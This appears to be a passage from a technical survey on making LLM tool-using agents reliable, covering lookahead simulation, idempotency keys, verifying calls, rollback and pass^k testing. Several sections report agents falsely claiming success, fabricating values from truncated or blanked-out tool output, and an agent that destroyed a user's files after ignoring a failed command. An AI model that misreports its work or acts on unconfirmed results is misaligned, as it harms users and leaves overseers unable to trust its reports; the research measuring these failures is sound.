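If a simulator predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of predicting ten steps in a row correctly. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each step.

Prediction errors are often correlated. If ten predictions, each 90% likely to be right, all depend on the same unread setting, they may all be right or all be wrong, so the whole sequence is still 90% likely to be right. But one error can also cause others, because the simulator builds each prediction on the previous one. Gu and colleagues saw this when they extended WebDreamer's lookahead from one step to two and three. WebDreamer still did better than it did without lookahead, but by a smaller margin. When imagining later steps, the LLM proposed useful actions that weren't available on the page it had predicted,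 so every option began to look promising.

Looking one step ahead and then observing the real result avoids most of this, but it misses harm that appears only later. In the earlier clearance example, assigning the first asset looks harmless because the problem arises only when the agent assigns the second. An agent with an unreliable simulator can deal with this by looking further ahead only for calls it can't undo.

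### Simulating only the relevant actions

Lookahead also takes much more computation when there are many possible actions. Suppose an agent has n actions and only one sequence of L actions solves the task. An agent that tries random sequences needs nᴸ attempts on average. If it considers only k relevant actions, it needs kᴸ. With 20 actions, 4 of them relevant, and a sequence of five, considering only the relevant actions reduces the average from 3.2 million attempts to 1,024.

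In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026), an LLM first lists the affordances, which are actions that would achieve their intended result in the current state, such as a robot picking up a block that has nothing on top of it. A partial model then predicts the results of only those actions.

If the list omits an action that the task requires, the agent will never find the solution. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small total probability ε. With ε = 0.1 in the example above, a task that needs four listed actions and one excluded action takes about 62,000 attempts, and a task that needs only listed actions takes about 1,700. They also prove that an agent can adjust ε automatically and need at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as it would with the best value, where L is the number of steps. For five steps, this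 factor is about 35.

In their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together. With three blocks, the full model found no rewarding state within its four simulations, while the partial model found one after an average of 2.75 simulations and finished the task in five steps. Using a programmed list of afforded actions reduced the number of steps to two, so errors in the LLM's list added steps. With five blocks, the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 in the test environment, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven, the rewards were 0.21 and −0.84. Each result is an average of only four runs, and the partial model's reward with seven blocks varied widely.

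For tool-using agents, the filter could drop calls that read a setting, because an LLM asked for relevant actions might leave out a call that does nothing to complete the task. A developer can prevent this by always keeping the read-only calls on the list.

### Keeping several outcomes per action

An agent that simulates only the most likely result of each action will overlook the others. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two stocks. The first always earns 0.9. The second earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 0.6. RAP, an earlier planner, assumes that each action leads to its most frequent result, so it values the second stock at 1 and chooses it.

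PlanU builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions, revisits the more successful ones more often, and normally records each action's average return. PlanU lets one action lead to several states and records the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles. It also adds a bonus for unfamiliar states to encourage exploration.

The main test was Blocksworld, a block-stacking task in which each action had a 20% chance of failing and changing nothing. With Llama-3.1-8B, PlanU solved 84% of four-step tasks and 52% of six-step tasks, while RAP solved 55% and 26%. Two versions of RAP adapted to handle uncertainty scored 8 to 11 points below PlanU. On 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, PlanU completed 38% and the best competitor 23%. On an online shopping benchmark with only ten tasks, PlanU completed five and the best competitor three.

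Deng and colleagues tested how agents handle chance more than how they handle hidden state, since an agent whose action fails in these tasks can usually succeed by trying again. PlanU also gets the next states in its search by acting in the real environment. This is safe only in a sandbox, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states makes it riskier elsewhere.

By default, PlanU ranks actions by the average of their distributions, so the benefit in the stock example comes from allowing more than one outcome. The paper also describes a ranking that takes into account the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but quantiles can miss rare harm. For the purge tool at a 5% risk, both percentiles are 10, so the gap is zero, while the average of −40.5 reflects the risk.

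Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WebUncertainty*, use the agent's uncertainty to decide how to plan. An LLM first rates how uncertain the task is, from 0 to 1. If the rating is 0.4 or lower, the agent divides the whole task into subgoals, and otherwise it plans only the next one. For each subgoal, the agent proposes several actions with a confidence score for each. The system calculates two quantities from these scores:

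- epistemic uncertainty, meant to show a lack of knowledge: EU = 1 − E
- aleatoric uncertainty, meant to show a choice between several good options: AU = H × E

Here E is the average confidence, and H is the entropy of the scores, scaled so that it is 1 when all scores are equal. Two actions with a confidence of 0.9 each give EU = 0.1 and AU = 0.9, while two with 0.2 each give EU = 0.8 and AU = 0.2. When an action leads to a poor result, the search penalises it heavily if EU and AU are both high, and mildly if only EU is high. If only AU is high, the search tries another of the proposed actions. If both are low, it requests new ones.

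With GPT-4 Turbo, WebUncertainty completed 46.9% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 43.1% for the best competitor. On 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites, it completed 65.9% and the competitor 64.3%, a difference of two tasks. With another model, Qwen-Max, removing the two uncertainty measures lowered success from 63.6% to 54.3% on WebVoyager and by 3.4 points on WebArena. Always planning the whole task, or always planning only the next subgoal, lowered success by 5.5 to 7 points on WebVoyager but by at most 2 points on WebArena.

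The measures help the search, but they don't clearly separate lack of knowledge from ambiguity. An agent that gives one action a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.1 clearly prefers the first, but its EU is 0.5 because the second lowers the average. The scores also describe the LLM's confidence in its actions, not its belief about the state, so an agent that wrongly assumes the purge setting names the test copy could give the purge a confidence of 0.99.

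### Whether better predictions lead to better choices

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that was accurate by design. Before taking an action, an agent could choose to try it in a copy of the environment. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on tasks that included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over four kinds of task.

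| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with it | Tasks in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

With the simulator, only the two GPT-5 models improved overall, and six of the nine models did worse. Results fell further when the researchers required the models to use it. GPT-5 improved clearly on the frozen lake task, where one wrong step ends the attempt, rising from 77% to 89%, but its average across tasks doesn't show this.

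Many agents got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues found that runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but this may be because agents simulate more on harder tasks. The set-up could also explain some of the harm, because each simulated action in the published procedure uses up one of a limited number of steps, which leaves fewer for real actions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none had been trained to use a simulator.

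These results seem to conflict with those of WebDreamer, where a less accurate simulator helped. One likely reason is that WebDreamer's code always executes the highest-scoring action among the candidates it simulates. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the agent had to decide what to simulate and how to use the result, even when it was required to simulate. No experiment compares the two designs directly, but a developer with a good simulator should probably let code choose among the simulated actions.

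An agent can also fail to use information that its model already contains. *Represented but Not Used* tests for this in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on small grid mazes and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the value of each action from the model's internal activations. In the mazes, they defined the best action from the part of the map the agent had seen, so hidden walls can't explain the agent's errors.

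In 34–58% of maze states, the probe identified the best action but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 2%. In the shop, the corresponding figures were 40–44% and 8–13%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the actions, but the model may not have ranked them itself, since the researchers trained the probe on the correct rankings.

A second experiment gives some evidence that the information can affect choices. The researchers changed the activations during a task to favour the action the probe ranked highest. The average reward of Qwen2.5-32B in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B in the mazes rose from 14% to 30%. Gains for the other model and task combinations were smaller. Part of the improvement in the mazes may have come from a separate rule that replaced moves into known walls.

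This method needs access to the model's activations, so it won't work with a model available only through an API. The practical lesson for developers is to measure an agent's predictions and choices separately. If an agent runs a purge after predicting that it will delete live records, a rule in code that blocks the call will help, but a better simulator won't.

### When a call can't be undone

Irreversible calls should come as late in a plan as possible. Suppose an agent must book a non-refundable flight for 300 and a hotel room with free cancellation, and there is a 20% chance that no suitable room is left. Booking the flight first has an expected loss of 0.2 × 300 = 60. Booking the room first avoids this loss, and if the flight turns out to be full, the agent can cancel the room. The reversible steps also return observations that may correct the agent's belief before it commits. However,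 the agent should run any check that the irreversible call depends on just before that call, because an earlier result may be out of date.

Agents should also prefer calls that keep their options open. Suppose the purge tool has an alternative that moves old records to an archive. Archiving test records is worth 8 instead of 10 because of the storage cost, and restoring live records after a mistake costs 50. At a 5% risk, the expected value of archiving is

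0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.1

compared with −40.5 for purging. Purging is better only if the risk is below about 0.2%. If the agent can read the setting, it should still do that first, since reading has an expected value of 8.5. Archiving is most useful when no read is available. It also depends on the restore actually working, which the developer should test in advance.

Asking the user works like a read, but usually takes more time. Suppose the time lost by asking is worth 3, and the user always knows the right answer. At a 5% risk, asking first has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5. That is better than archiving without checking but worse than reading the setting, so the agent should ask only about things it can't look up. At a 0.2% risk, asking prevents an expected loss of just 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, which is less than the 3 lost by asking.

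If the agent can't estimate the risk, it can compare the loss from asking with the whole possible loss. For the purge tool, the agent should then always ask, because the possible loss of 1,000 is far more than the 3 lost by asking. Applying this rule to every write would produce constant questions, so it makes sense only for calls that the agent can't undo. The agent also has to state in its question which database the call would clean, or admit that it doesn't know. At a 5% risk, asking is worse than doing nothing if the user would approve more than about 13% of purges aimed at the live database.

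## Confirming, retrying and undoing calls

Even after a well-chosen call, an agent may not know what happened. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply before the time limit. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request got lost on the way to the server, so the customer was not charged, or the server charged the customer and its reply got lost.

If 1% of requests and 1% of replies get lost, independently of each other, the two cases have these probabilities:

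- request lost: 0.01
- request arrives but reply lost: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

The probability of a timeout is therefore 0.0199, and the probability that the customer has paid, given a timeout, is 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about 0.497. An agent that repeats the call after every timeout will charge the customer twice in about half of those cases, or about 98 times over 10,000 payments. An agent that never repeats the call will leave about 100 customers uncharged.

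### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, which works as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the software that runs the agent creates a key for this payment and stores it.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The server looks up the key. If the key is new, the server charges the customer and saves the key together with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the software sends the same request again with the same key.
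5. If the server already has the key, it returns the saved result without charging again.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that if the server executes each key at most once, resending a request with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one charge. This holds even if the first request is delayed and arrives after the second.

The protection depends on how the software creates the key. A common method is to compute it from the tool's name and arguments, so a reworded call gets a new key. Shahin's *Stopping the LLM from calling the same tool twice* gives hypothetical examples, such as an agent that writes an amount as 184000 and then as 184000.0, or a phone number with and without its country code. An agent that creates its own keys may also treat a retry as a new attempt and give it a new key. If a customer wants to make the same payment twice, a key computed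 from the arguments will wrongly block the second one. It is safer for the software to assign one key to each intended operation and reuse it however the model words the retry.

Keys also can't catch a repeated effect when the calls go to two different tools. In another of Shahin's hypothetical cases, an agent creates an invoice and then sends a receipt, but the receipt tool uses an old template that charges the saved card again. To prevent this, each tool would have to declare which resources it changes, so the software could block a second charge for the same order.

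Preventing duplicates doesn't complete the task. In the one real incident that Shahin reports, an agent had to summarise a product catalogue, share the document and email someone about it. Its only relevant tool created documents, and the agent called it seven times with the same arguments, which created seven empty files. A key would have reduced these to one empty file.

### How often agents repeat a call that worked

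Li tested nine models in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden log recorded every real effect. In the basic version, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. The table shows how often four of the models caused a duplicate effect in that version and in another where every tool that needed a key accepted one.

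| What happened to the call | Few tools accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| took effect, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| arrived only after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| timed out with half of a batch done | 25% | 0% |
| reached the server twice | 74% | 7% |

When agents could attach a key, they did so in 98% of runs. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent repeated a delayed request with its original key. Almost all the remaining duplicates after a delay came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

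When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for the effect before retrying. Each task told them to do everything exactly once, and all the models did somewhat worse without that instruction. But checking first fails when the request is still on its way, and Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can solve this. If a request is lost, the agent must eventually resend it to complete the task. If the request is instead delayed for longer than the agent waits, the agent sees exactly the same things, so it also resends the request. The original then arrives, and both take effect.

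Waiting works only if the maximum delay is known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs. With keys, this rose to 92%, and the runs took about one simulated minute.

In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), 66% of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash had at least one duplicate after a lost reply, compared with 14% of the LIMBO runs where a check could reveal what had happened. This is probably because software in UndoBench's basic set-up repeats every failed call up to three times, whatever the model would have done. Similarly, when Li added automatic retries to LIMBO, the share of runs with exactly one of each effect fell from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries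 for any call that changes something and has no key.

UndoBench also varies when the failure occurs. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four multi-step workflows, counting only runs that succeeded without the fault.

| When the fault occurred | Repeat the call | Repeat it with a key | Check first, then repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
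| partway through | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| after the change, with the reply lost | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Keys helped little here because most of the servers ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made every server in the full 12-workflow test recognise keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%. But keys do not help when a change stops halfway. All the recoveries in the middle row came from one cloud workflow, where the check could show which part was finished. In a Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that neither checking nor repeating the call removed.

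### Checking what a call did

A reply that reports success needs checking too, because the purge tool returns "purge completed" whichever database it cleans. The check works like the prediction tests described earlier, but it runs on the live system. Before the call, the agent writes down what should change and what must stay the same. Afterwards it reads the affected records and compares them with what it wrote.

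If the result matches the agent's prediction, the agent can continue. If nothing has changed, it can repeat the call, and if only some of the changes were made, it should make the rest. For the purge tool, the agent would count the old records in both databases before and after the call. A drop in the live count would show that the tool had deleted live records by mistake, and they could only be restored from a backup.

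A check that misses recent changes is still useful. In the payment example, suppose the agent looks for the charge after a timeout and finds none, and that such a search misses an existing charge 10% of the time. The probability that the customer has paid is then

0.497 × 0.1 / (0.497 × 0.1 + 0.503 × 1) ≈ 0.09

so a retry would cause a double charge in about 9% of these cases instead of half.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put such a check into the software around the tools. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the software repeats a call only after "false". The check also compares the contents of records, because an invoice can exist but lack its amount. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.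 The evidence is limited to one small model and two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each setting.

An unconfirmed step does the most harm when later steps build on it. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta described how Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost his files while moving them to a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder had failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before. Listing the parent directory after the first command would have shown that the folder was missing.

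### ThinkingBox-Bench: confirmed but not recorded

An agent can also report a change it never made. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but its special requests field is still empty. Someone who read only the conversation would count this as a success.

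ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks in retail, car insurance, travel, online banking and consulting. Every run starts from the same records in a fresh environment, and a simulated user gives details such as the booking number only when asked. At the end, code compares the records with the required state. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. The order of the agent's calls doesn't matter. An LLM judge checks only requirements about wording, such as whether the agent said that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

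Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. Average success ranged from 4.7% for Mistral-Large-3 to 65.4% for GPT-5.4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 58.5%. GPT-5.4 completed 462 tasks at least once but only 128 every time. None of the models is from the current generation.

Of the average model's failed runs, 77.5% involved a tool error or failed lookup that the agent did not recover from. In another 12.1% the agent made a wrong change, in 7.9% it gave a poor answer, and in 2.5% it never attempted the required change. The 2.5% figure doesn't measure how often agents falsely report success, because they can do that after any kind of failure.

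Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claimed success in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. Agents claimed a success that the database contradicted in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. The figure for telecom support was 3%, perhaps because the simulated customer there could check the result. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

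A second LLM that reads the conversation is a poor safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) at telling false successes from real ones. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.83, but reading the record, where possible, shows directly whether the agent succeeded.

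### Failures without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how well agents notice faulty replies. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks while the test software introduced one fault per run. The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of cases when it contained an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right. The rate at which reasoning models noticed faults was 9.3 points lower than that of their non-reasoning counterparts.

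Agents are especially likely to invent answers when a tool returns incomplete data. In one run from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a file, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was 48,750. Across four models and 2,100 runs with faults, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of cases with truncated or degraded data and in 15.3% where the system denied access.

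The difference was even larger in simple lookups. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash replies that never contained the requested value. When the status was "error", the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of its responses were dishonest, meaning it gave a value anyway or invented a reason for not giving one.

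Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. But in Kraishan's tests, telling agents to check every result made no difference. The results probably differ because the lookup replies in Sethi's tests were visibly unusable, while Kraishan's wrong values looked normal. A model that has to state the retrieval status will detect a missing value, but it can't detect a normal-looking wrong value without something to compare it with.

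Kaynar and colleagues implemented part of that comparison in code. Their monitor rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output, and it recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. A second LLM also watches for repeated errors. Together, these checks raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the sum of 32,000 would pass both code checks, because it is correct for the rows the agent received. Detecting the missing half requires a separate row count.

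### ToolBench-X: recovery and repetition

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Each task contains one of five types of fault but can still be solved. The last column shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over 12 models.

| Fault | Example | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| specification drift | a field has a different name from the one in the documentation | 42% |
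| invocation error | an argument gets lost before it reaches the tool | 26% |
| execution failure | the tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| output drift | the result has an unexpected format or unit | 58% |
| cross-source conflict | two tools return inconsistent data | 32% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. After the first error, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44–76% of cases depending on the model. How often a model did this had little to do with its score. In nearly half the failed runs, the agent kept making calls without getting closer to a solution.

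To find out what the agents lacked, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance at the tasks they had failed, using a sample of 200. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the description. So the models could often recover once they knew what was wrong, and a precise error message from a tool gives them much of that information.

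The right response depends on the cause. The first four rows of this table follow the faults in LIMBO.

| What the agent sees | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| timeout or general server error | the call worked, got lost or is still on its way | resend with the same key, or check first if there is no key |
| timeout during a batch | part of the batch is done | read the records and send only the missing items |
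| "try again later" | nothing changed | wait, then repeat |
| "unknown field" | the tool's parameters have changed | correct the arguments |
| "permission denied" | nothing changed | find another permitted route or report the failure |

### Dry runs, snapshots and compensating actions

Several techniques make a wrong call cheaper, either by catching it before it takes effect or by reversing it afterwards.

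| Technique | How it works | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| dry run | the server reports what a call would change without changing it | rule out later changes to the state, or show rules that run only on real writes |
| sandbox | the agent works on an isolated copy | reproduce live settings and users that the copy lacks |
| transaction | the database applies a group of changes together or not at all | take back an email sent before the group failed |
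| snapshot | the system saves the state and can restore it | restore anything outside the saved area, or keep other users' later work |
| compensating action | a second call offsets the first, such as a refund for a charge | erase the fact that the first call happened |

In a dry run, the system that holds the hidden state predicts what a call would do without executing it. For the purge tool, it could return "would delete 40,000 records from the live database". If the dry run takes as long as reading the setting, it has the same expected value of 8.5. It can also show how the permission and the invoice rule would affect the result.

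Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (*AgentRewind*, 2026) built a system that saves an agent's working files and context at every step. An agent that is stuck can return to an earlier step of its choice with a summary of what went wrong. They tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and removed parts of it to see which mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
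| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent's history then describes an earlier version of the files, so the rewind itself creates hidden state. The benchmark suits the method, because the agent learns after each submission which requirement it failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

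AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent sends an email and then rewinds to an earlier step, the email stays sent, and the agent may send another. Idempotency keys may not prevent the duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents issue different calls after a restore, so duplicate detection misses them. It proposes using a second LLM to compare the meaning of each irreversible call with earlier ones.

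Compensating actions are often the only option for undoing calls to outside services. Database researchers call a sequence of steps with such actions a saga. If an agent books a hotel and then a flight but fails to book a car, it cancels the flight and then the hotel. *POLAR* (2026) describes two related agent systems. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which an "undo agent" uses to reverse a repair that has made things worse. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery sequence in advance, so that a person can inspect it before approving the call.

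Hidden rules limit compensation as well as prediction. In the earlier clearance example, taking the fourth asset back restores neither the user's clearance nor the assets that the second workflow removed. To undo a cascade, the agent needs a log of everything that changed. Few systems keep such a log. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that reversing outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

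### Whether safer tools can replace better predictions

If every call were repeatable and reversible, an agent would hardly need to predict its effects. The results on retries support this argument. For requests that were delayed or delivered twice, Li attributes 81% of the explained variation in duplicates to the tool's design, such as whether it accepts a key, and 8% to the choice of model. Improving a tool also helps every agent that uses it, while a better model has to be tested again on each system.

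For deletions, the argument depends on how reliably someone notices a mistake. With the payoffs used earlier and a 5% risk, purging without reading the setting is the better choice only if a mistake costs less than 20. Suppose restoring the live records costs 10, but only if someone notices the loss while the backup still exists, which happens with probability d. Otherwise the loss is 1,000. The expected cost of a mistake is then

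10d + 1,000(1 − d)

which is below 20 only if d is above about 99%. If people notice 60% of such mistakes, the expected cost is 406, and the agent should still read the setting first. Undo therefore can't replace checks when errors are silent.

Undoing a call also can't help when the harm is immediate, as when an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person. An idempotency key would only prevent the email from being sent more than once.

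A safety feature can also make an agent less careful. Li added software that checked for an earlier effect before allowing a retry, and told the models about it. When requests were delayed, GPT-6-sol then asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the software couldn't detect requests that were still on their way. Developers who add such a feature should tell the agent which failures it doesn't cover.

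## Measuring whether the whole agent is reliable

A builder who has added keys, checks and ways to undo calls still needs to know how often the whole agent succeeds. One run per task can't show this, because the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Sometimes this happens because the LLM picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point may issue different calls. In other cases the hidden state differs between the runs, which requires a different fix.

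### Two agents with the same average

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Coding tests commonly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

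Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One is erratic, with a 90% chance of success in every run, whatever the hidden state. The other is state-dependent, always succeeding in 90% of hidden states and always failing in the rest. A tester draws a hidden state, holds it fixed for eight attempts, and repeats this with many other states.

| | Erratic agent | State-dependent agent |
|---|---|---|
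| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8, same state for all eight attempts | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| pass^8, new state for every attempt | 43% | 43% |
| At least one success in eight attempts from the same state | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Two runs from the same state disagree | 18% | 0% |

When the state-dependent agent makes eight attempts from the same state, they either all succeed or all fail, so its pass^8 equals its average success rate. If the tester draws a new state for every attempt, both agents have the same pass^8 of 43%.

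Most real agents fall somewhere in between. Let p be the chance of success in a given state and m its average over all states. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is randomness within a state, including randomness from the environment, such as lost requests. The second is how much p differs between states. The total is 0.09 for both agents, all from the first part for the erratic agent and all from the second for the state-dependent one. To estimate the first part, the tester can run the agent twice from each state and halve the share of pairs with different outcomes.

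If most of the variation is within states, the agent already has what it needs to succeed at least some of the time. The builder can make the instructions more precise, move fixed sequences of calls into code, or check the result and retry if a failed attempt changed nothing.

Retrying doesn't help the state-dependent agent. It needs to read the missing setting, to have the rules included in its prompt, or to be instructed to stop and report when it can't find out the setting.

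### A test that varies the hidden state

To measure both parts, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write one request, and keep its wording, the tools and the agent's instructions the same in every run.
2. List the hidden conditions that could change the right outcome, and build a starting state for each combination that matters.
3. Work out the correct final state for each start.
4. Run the agent several times from each start, resetting the environment between runs.
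5. Score the final state, the side effects and the agent's report separately.

Testers can adapt existing benchmarks in this way. In τ-bench's shop, the agent may exchange an order only if its status is "delivered". A tester could keep a customer's request to exchange an office chair and create two starting states, one in which the order has been delivered and one in which it is still pending. The correct final database would be different for each.

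The next table applies the design to an agent that purges immediately and then repeats the tool's reply to the user. The results are hypothetical and use the frequencies from the earlier purge example. When the setting names the live database, the right outcome is to delete nothing.

| Hidden state | Share of real cases | Right final state | Side effects | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 95% | 5 of 5 | none | 5 of 5 |
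| Live database, deletion blocked | 2% | 5 of 5 | none | 5 of 5 |
| Live database, invoice rule off | 1.5% | 0 of 5 | live records lost | 0 of 5 |
| Live database, invoice rule on | 1.5% | 0 of 5 | live records and invoices lost | 0 of 5 |

A benchmark that always starts from the test copy covers only the top row, so this agent gets a perfect pass^k for any k, although 3% of real runs would destroy live data. More repetitions from the same start can't reveal this, because they measure the agent's randomness and this agent is deterministic.

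### How many starting states to test

The calculation is the same as for trial calls of a tool. If an agent fails in 2% of hidden states, n independent random starts all miss the problem with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 starts. If the agent fails in only half of its runs from those states, the failure rate per run drops to 1% and the tester needs 299.

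Repeated runs from the same start are a poor substitute for runs from different starts. With 160 runs, a tester who uses 160 different starts has a 96% chance of including a bad state, while one who runs 20 starts eight times each has a 33% chance. Using fewer starts also makes the estimate of average success less precise. For the state-dependent agent, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points with 160 starts and 6.7 with 20. Most runs should therefore start from new states, with a second run from some of them to measure randomness.

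The tester can set known dangerous conditions by hand, so random starting states should be used to find conditions that nobody has listed. Where possible, these states should come from copies of real installations, because a program that generates them varies only what its author thought of. Even 149 runs without a failure can miss rarer problems. For a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in one state in a thousand, the tester needs 2,995 random starts.

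### Where inconsistency predicts failure

Several 2026 studies repeat tasks from a fixed starting state to test whether differences between the runs matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. The ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so nearly all the variation came from the models.

Across runs of the same task, the sequences of tools were more similar than the arguments, averaging 0.87 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. When sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Variation in arguments had no significant relationship with success, because the arguments differed mostly in search wording or date format. The link between sequence similarity and correctness is partly due to the scoring, since a run that skips a required tool counts as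 incorrect and also has a different sequence.

Ambiguous requests made the arguments less consistent, with a similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clear ones. Ambiguity is also associated with lower reliability on the leaderboard of CAR-bench, another benchmark for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass^3 of 80% on its basic tasks and 46% on those that require the agent to resolve an ambiguity.

Varying arguments are not harmless when they contain a dose. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record system. They did this at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random an LLM's word choice is. At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in every one:

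- In 28 tasks, runs that placed an order recorded different codes, values, medications or doses.
- In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none.
- In 22 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing verdict despite the differences.

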